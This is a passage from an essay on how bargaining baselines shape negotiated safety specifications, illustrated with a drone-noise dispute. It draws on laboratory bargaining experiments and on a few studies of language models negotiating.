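| 1, 7 (present rules, if worth more to the developer) | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |

In the last row, half weight leaves the developer with 6.5 units, less than the 7 it would have without a deal. Partial weight therefore also needs a floor that guarantees each party at least its baseline. With half weight and a residents' baseline of 1, the floor applies once the developer's baseline exceeds about 6.3, and above that point the result is the same as under deal-me-out.

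Partial weight is tempting when the parties can't agree on a baseline, because a rule that depends less on the baseline leaves them less to argue about. Between the first two rows, the residents' share changes by 3 units under full weight, by 1.5 under half weight and not at all under deal-me-out.

But they may instead have to argue about how to score the residents' wellbeing. Suppose someone adds 2 units to the residents' score for every outcome, with or without a deal. The outcomes themselves are the same, but the total is now 12, and the baselines under present rules are 3 for the residents and 5 for the other party. The Nash rule gives the residents 5 on the new scale, which is the same outcome as 3 on the old one. Deal-me-out gives them 6, or 4 on the old scale, down from 5. Half weight gives them 3.5 on the old scale, down from 4.

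Under deal-me-out and partial weight, then, the zero of each party's scale works like a second baseline. In the laboratory the zero is obvious, because £0 means leaving with no money from the bargain, but noise, risk and convenience have no obvious zero. The two rules also need a common unit for both parties, since an equal split of the total can't be defined without one.

A better way to deal with doubt about the baseline is to average the payoffs from situations that could really occur without a deal. If a court is equally likely to ground the drones or to leave the present rules in force, the residents can expect 2 units without a deal and the developer 3. The Nash rule then gives the residents 4.5, halfway between 6 and 3, and rescoring the residents' wellbeing would not change the outcome.

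### Would the parties have agreed to it?

The argument for giving the baseline less weight starts from the premise that a safety specification should reflect what the affected people would accept after deliberating together, as Dalrymple and colleagues hope. When people bargain for themselves, a better fallback usually moves the deal less than it would under the Nash rule. A specification that counts the baseline in full will therefore favour the party with the better fallback more than an agreement between the same people would.

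The first problem is choosing $k$. For pairs without dominant bargaining power, Anbarci and Feltovich estimated 0.25 in the demand game and 0.68 in unstructured bargaining. Under present rules, the residents would get 4.5 units with the lower figure and about 3.6 with the higher one. To choose between them, the designer would have to say which game the parties would have played, which can't be determined from the facts about drones.

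The demand game is a poor model for a specification, because a program that computes the division doesn't have to guess what anyone will accept. If players respond weakly to disagreement payoffs because their demands might clash, a specification that copied their response would reproduce the effect of a risk it had removed. This objection is weaker for the 0.68 from unstructured bargaining, where talks can continue after a refused proposal.

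A fixed partial weight also describes strong parties poorly. A developer with a baseline of 7 has dominant bargaining power, and the Aberdeen subjects responded almost fully to such power in unstructured bargaining. The developer is unlikely to accept 6.5, which is below its baseline.

Even a perfect forecast of what people would agree to isn't a standard of fairness. Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects gave up large sums when they bargained face to face, while the Aberdeen subjects, who bargained anonymously, mostly didn't. It would be odd if the fair limit on drone noise depended on whether the negotiators could see each other. The subjects Binmore and his co-authors trained in 1993 also tended to call fair whatever their own group ended up doing.

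The experiments are better evidence about who will refuse to sign. In Navarro and Veszteg's failed negotiations, the weaker party often turned down a profitable offer that would have left it earning less than its partner. Residents offered 3 units against the developer's 7 may do the same, although refusing would leave them with 1. A designer who needs their signature then has a practical reason to offer 4, and should give that reason rather than claim that fairness requires 4.

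### Are the drones flying while the parties talk?

The strategic theory gives a different reason for treating some baselines as floors. A payoff counts in full only if a party can receive it without walking out, and the same 5 units might be available during bargaining or only after leaving.

Suppose the drones stay on the ground during the talks, but the developer may end the talks at any time and fly under present rules. During the talks, the residents have 3 units and the developer has 1. The Nash rule would give the residents 6 and the developer 4, but the developer could get 5 by leaving, so the theory predicts 5 each. If the drones are already in the air, the residents have 1 unit during the talks and the developer has 5. The theory then predicts 3 for the residents and 7 for the developer. Launching before the talks therefore gains the developer 2 units, even though flying under present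 rules is worth 5 units to it in both cases.

Each candidate baseline can be put to the same question:

- No deployment counts in full if the law grounds the drones until both sides sign.
- The present situation counts in full if it simply continues during the talks.
- A party's best alternative is a floor if the party must leave to take it. It then no longer matters that the residents' 3 units and the developer's 5 belong to different situations, because an agreement can respect both as floors.
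- The non-cooperative equilibrium counts in full if each party would fall back on its own best action once the talks had collapsed.
- The threat point counts in full only if the parties have really bound themselves to carry out their threats.

All of this describes what patient, self-interested negotiators would settle on. The good fit of deal-me-out in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment suggests that real subjects don't reliably draw the distinction. A designer who uses the test is relying on the theory, with little support from observed behaviour.

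### Totals or gains

Theorists often start by subtracting each party's disagreement payoff, so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), a mathematical comparison of bargaining rules, does this. Under the Nash rule, the subtraction doesn't change the outcome, because one can divide the surplus and then add the disagreement payoffs back.

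Anbarci and Feltovich expect, but haven't tested, that people who receive their disagreement payoffs in advance will split the remainder equally. If they do, setting the disagreement point to zero is "clearly not innocuous". People would be reacting to the absolute amounts as well as to their gains.

Anyone who asks the parties to approve a specification has to choose between showing them totals and showing them gains. Under present rules, the residents and the developer could look at either pair of columns:

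| Agreement | Residents' total | Developer's total | Residents' gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the total | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Nash rule | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

A resident who sees only totals will probably think 5–5 is the obvious compromise, while one who sees only gains will think the Nash row is. The developer would like the parties to see gains, and the residents' lawyer would prefer totals. Moore and colleagues presented their health proposals as improvements on current conditions, so the people who approved of the Nash rule's choice were looking at gains.

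Showing all four columns is the honest choice, though people may still look at only two. A designer who consults many residents could show totals to half of them and gains to the other half. If the two groups choose different agreements, their choices reflect the display as well as their preferences.

### Buying a better baseline

A party that knows how the rule works can try to improve its baseline before the negotiation. Morita and Servátka (2018) gave people this chance in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*. A seller and a buyer could divide 100 tokens. The seller began with 10 tokens and could keep them or spend them on a fallback worth 25, 35 or 65 tokens, depending on the treatment. The buyer then made a single offer. If the seller refused it, the buyer got nothing and the seller got only the fallback, if they had bought one.

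Buying a fallback adds nothing to the 100 tokens, so it wastes 10. If both players cared only about money, every seller would still buy one, because the buyer would offer almost nothing to a seller without a fallback and just enough to match the fallback of a seller who had one.

The 101 buyers in the first experiment stated in advance what they would offer in each case.

| Value of the fallback | Sellers who bought it | Average offer to a seller with it | Average offer to a seller without it |
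|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 35 | 57% | 43.9 | 38.1 |
| 65 | 84% | 56.2 | 45.1 |

The weak fallback cost 10 tokens but raised the average offer by less than 2. The fallback of 35 raised it by about 6, which still didn't cover the cost. The strong fallback was worth buying because its owner could refuse a low offer and take 65, while a seller who bought nothing could expect about 55, including the 10 tokens kept.

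In a second experiment, Morita and Servátka let some sellers choose the size of their fallback, and 28 of 32 chose 65. For other pairs, a computer chose at random. Buyers facing a fallback of 65 offered 64.8 tokens on average if the computer had chosen it and 58.1 if the seller had. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the averages and the conclusion agree.) When the seller had no fallback, buyers offered more if the seller had chosen this than if the computer had, 34.0 against 26.3. Buyers seem to have resented sellers for choosing a strong fallback and rewarded them for choosing none.

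The averages also show roughly how much buyers responded to the seller's fallback. When it rose from 25 to 65 tokens, they raised their offers by 29 tokens if the computer had chosen it and by 21 if the seller had. Selfish buyers would have raised them by 40. Feltovich had found that people responded more to a position someone had earned, so they may respond differently to a fallback bought purely as leverage than to one earned through work. But the two experiments used different games, and a direct comparison within one game would be stronger evidence.

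Nothing in a formula corresponds to this resentment. Suppose the residents' baseline is 1, and the developer can raise its own by renting an airfield it doesn't need. Raising it from 1 to 5 gains the developer 2 units under the Nash rule, 1 under half weight and nothing under deal-me-out. Raising it from 5 to 7 gains 1 more unit under the Nash rule, 1 under half weight with a floor, and 2 under deal-me-out. So deal-me-out, which uses the baseline only as a floor, removes the incentive to improve a weak position, but it gives the largest reward for further increases to a party that can raise its baseline above half of the total. Under any of these rules, the parties can limit the problem by taking the baseline from a date before anyone expected to negotiate.

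### Claiming a better baseline

Lying about a fallback is easier than acquiring one. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied 110 pairs of business students who played four rounds together. A proposer offered a share of a sum between $13 and $47, and a responder who refused received a fallback of $1 to $5. The responder could first send a message. Some proposers knew the fallback, while others knew only that it was between $1 and $8.

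Responders misled their partner in 61 of 440 messages, and 23 of those were outright lies. Coders scored each message 0 for honest, 1 for misleading and 2 for a lie. Most responders didn't lie even when they could, but the average score was about four times as high when their fallback was hidden (about 0.25) as when the proposer could see it (0.06).

Proposers who never learned the fallback also offered more than those who knew it, 46.6% of the money compared with 41.2%. That gap doesn't show that lying worked, because a proposer who thinks the fallback might be $8 has reason to offer more even without hearing a claim about it. However, *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) reports that empty threats and lies about private information changed offers and responses, both immediately and in later rounds.

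Proposers could also hide information, since some responders didn't know how much money there was to divide. Boles and colleagues found that proposers told more outright lies than responders and were most deceptive when they stood to gain most. Responders who learned that their proposer had lied in the first two rounds accepted only 36% of the next offers, compared with 79% among responders whose proposers' lies stayed hidden, although the offers were no smaller. The comparison rests on 25 pairs, but it suggests a risk for a developer who alone knows what the drones will earn. If the residents later find out that it understated the total, they may reject a revision of the specification that would have helped them.

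Under the Nash rule, a party that overstates its baseline by 1 unit gets half a unit more, as long as the deal still goes through. Auditors can check some baselines, such as noise levels before the first flight or the revenue from equipment in use elsewhere, but not a claim about how much somebody values a quiet evening. The theorem about private disagreement points implies that if a deal is certain, any rule that responds to such an unverifiable claim gives the party a reason to lie. The designer could instead estimate the value from outside evidence, such as what people pay for homes on quieter streets, so that no party's own statement sets its baseline.

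### Further from the laboratory

Nearly all of these experiments had two parties, an amount of money that both could see, and nobody outside the pair who could gain or lose by the deal. Safety specifications usually differ in all three respects, and the effect on outsiders matters most. Suppose a different flight path would add 1 unit for the residents and developer to share but leave people in the next district 2 units worse off. With present rules as the baseline, the Nash rule would give the two parties 3.5 and 7.5, half a unit more each, and this would count as an improvement because the Nash product leaves out the neighbours' loss. To protect the neighbours, the designer has to include them as a party with their own baseline or write a separate limit on what the specification may do to them.

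With three or more parties, the effect of a good fallback also depends on how many of them have to agree. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017), groups of three divided 100 tokens. One member proposed a division and all three voted. After each failed vote, the talks had a one-in-three chance of ending, in which case each member would receive a known fallback. The members' fallbacks were 20, 20 and 20; 0, 20 and 40; or 0, 0 and 60 tokens.

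If all three must agree, the familiar theory applies, and each member can expect their own fallback plus a third of the surplus. The member with a 60-token fallback should therefore average about 73 tokens. If two votes are enough, a proposer looks for the partner who will accept the smallest share, and the member with the best fallback needs the largest. Others therefore leave that member out, so a good fallback can lower what its owner expects to get.

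The votes partly followed this pattern. Under unanimity, the member with the highest fallback received the best offers and earned the most. Under majority rule, the others included that member significantly less often, but Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant loss of earnings only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. The drawback of unanimity was that proposals very often failed, whereas most passed at once under majority rule.

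When a committee approves specifications by majority, a strong baseline can thus become a disadvantage. In theory, some members may even help pass a plan that leaves them worse off than if the talks had broken down, because they fear that the next plan will exclude them. The specification itself therefore has to guarantee each member at least their baseline, since a majority vote doesn't.

### When language models do the bargaining

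Parties might let AI systems negotiate a specification for them. A useful experiment would vary what a language model gets if there is no deal and measure how much the agreed terms change. The experiments described here varied other things, so we can't combine their results to estimate this effect for language models, but they do give some evidence on whether such negotiators refuse deals below a minimum.

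The most informative study is a single-author preprint, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), which had copies of one model represent three groups. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback. In one game the fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, and the second voted no, so all three groups got their fallbacks.

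The main experiment ran 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In each game, one copy of the proposer saw only the payoffs, and another also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. Agreements that benefited every group rose from 6 to 31 when the proposer saw this count. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The model could respect a floor when it voted, but it often didn't use the other groups' floors when it proposed.

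The improvement is less impressive because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. A proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan half the time, and one that granted the request would have done so in all 60 games. Ali compared voting rules in an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group below its fallback. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone.

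Other models accept deals that they should refuse. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) counts agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum. The rate was 67.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini without a reasoning step, 14.7% for the same model with one, and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning. Ali's representatives may have done better partly because they saw an explicit comparison of each offer with their fallback before voting.

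Language models may also react to hidden information differently from people. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models haggled over a price. When both sides had full information, all five models settled on average close to the price that splits the surplus equally, within about 7% of the surplus. These averages don't show how the price would move if one side's fallback changed. When the seller lacked information that the buyer had, the price was above the equal split by 13% to 18% of the surplus, so the uninformed side did better. Among Boles and colleagues' students, by contrast, uninformed proposers had given more away. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that estimates from human subjects describe the software that will negotiate.

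### Putting the choice on record

The designer should first write down the baseline as a situation, with a date and who does what if there is no deal. "Present rules" is too vague, but from "the flight rules in force on 1 March, with no drones yet operating" the parties can tell what to measure and whether the developer would have to leave the talks to get its 5 units.

The next step is to run the rule with every baseline that a party has seriously proposed, and to publish the results next to those for the chosen one. If the results differ little, the parties can stop arguing about the baseline. In the drone case they differ a lot, and a specification that reported only the residents' 3 units or only their 6 would hide its most important decision, the choice of baseline.

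The verifier also has to check the floors, which the specification should state as separate conditions. Baselines are estimates, so each condition should use the high end of the estimated range. If life without drones is worth between 2 and 4 units to the residents, an agreement that gives them 3 hasn't been shown to leave them better off.

It also helps to check each result against the floors from all the proposed baselines together, here 3 units for the residents and 5 for the developer. The 6–4 division and the 5.5–4.5 division from half weight both fail because they give the developer less than 5. Any agreement giving the residents between 3 and 5 passes, so the parties can look for a deal in that range without first settling whose baseline is right.
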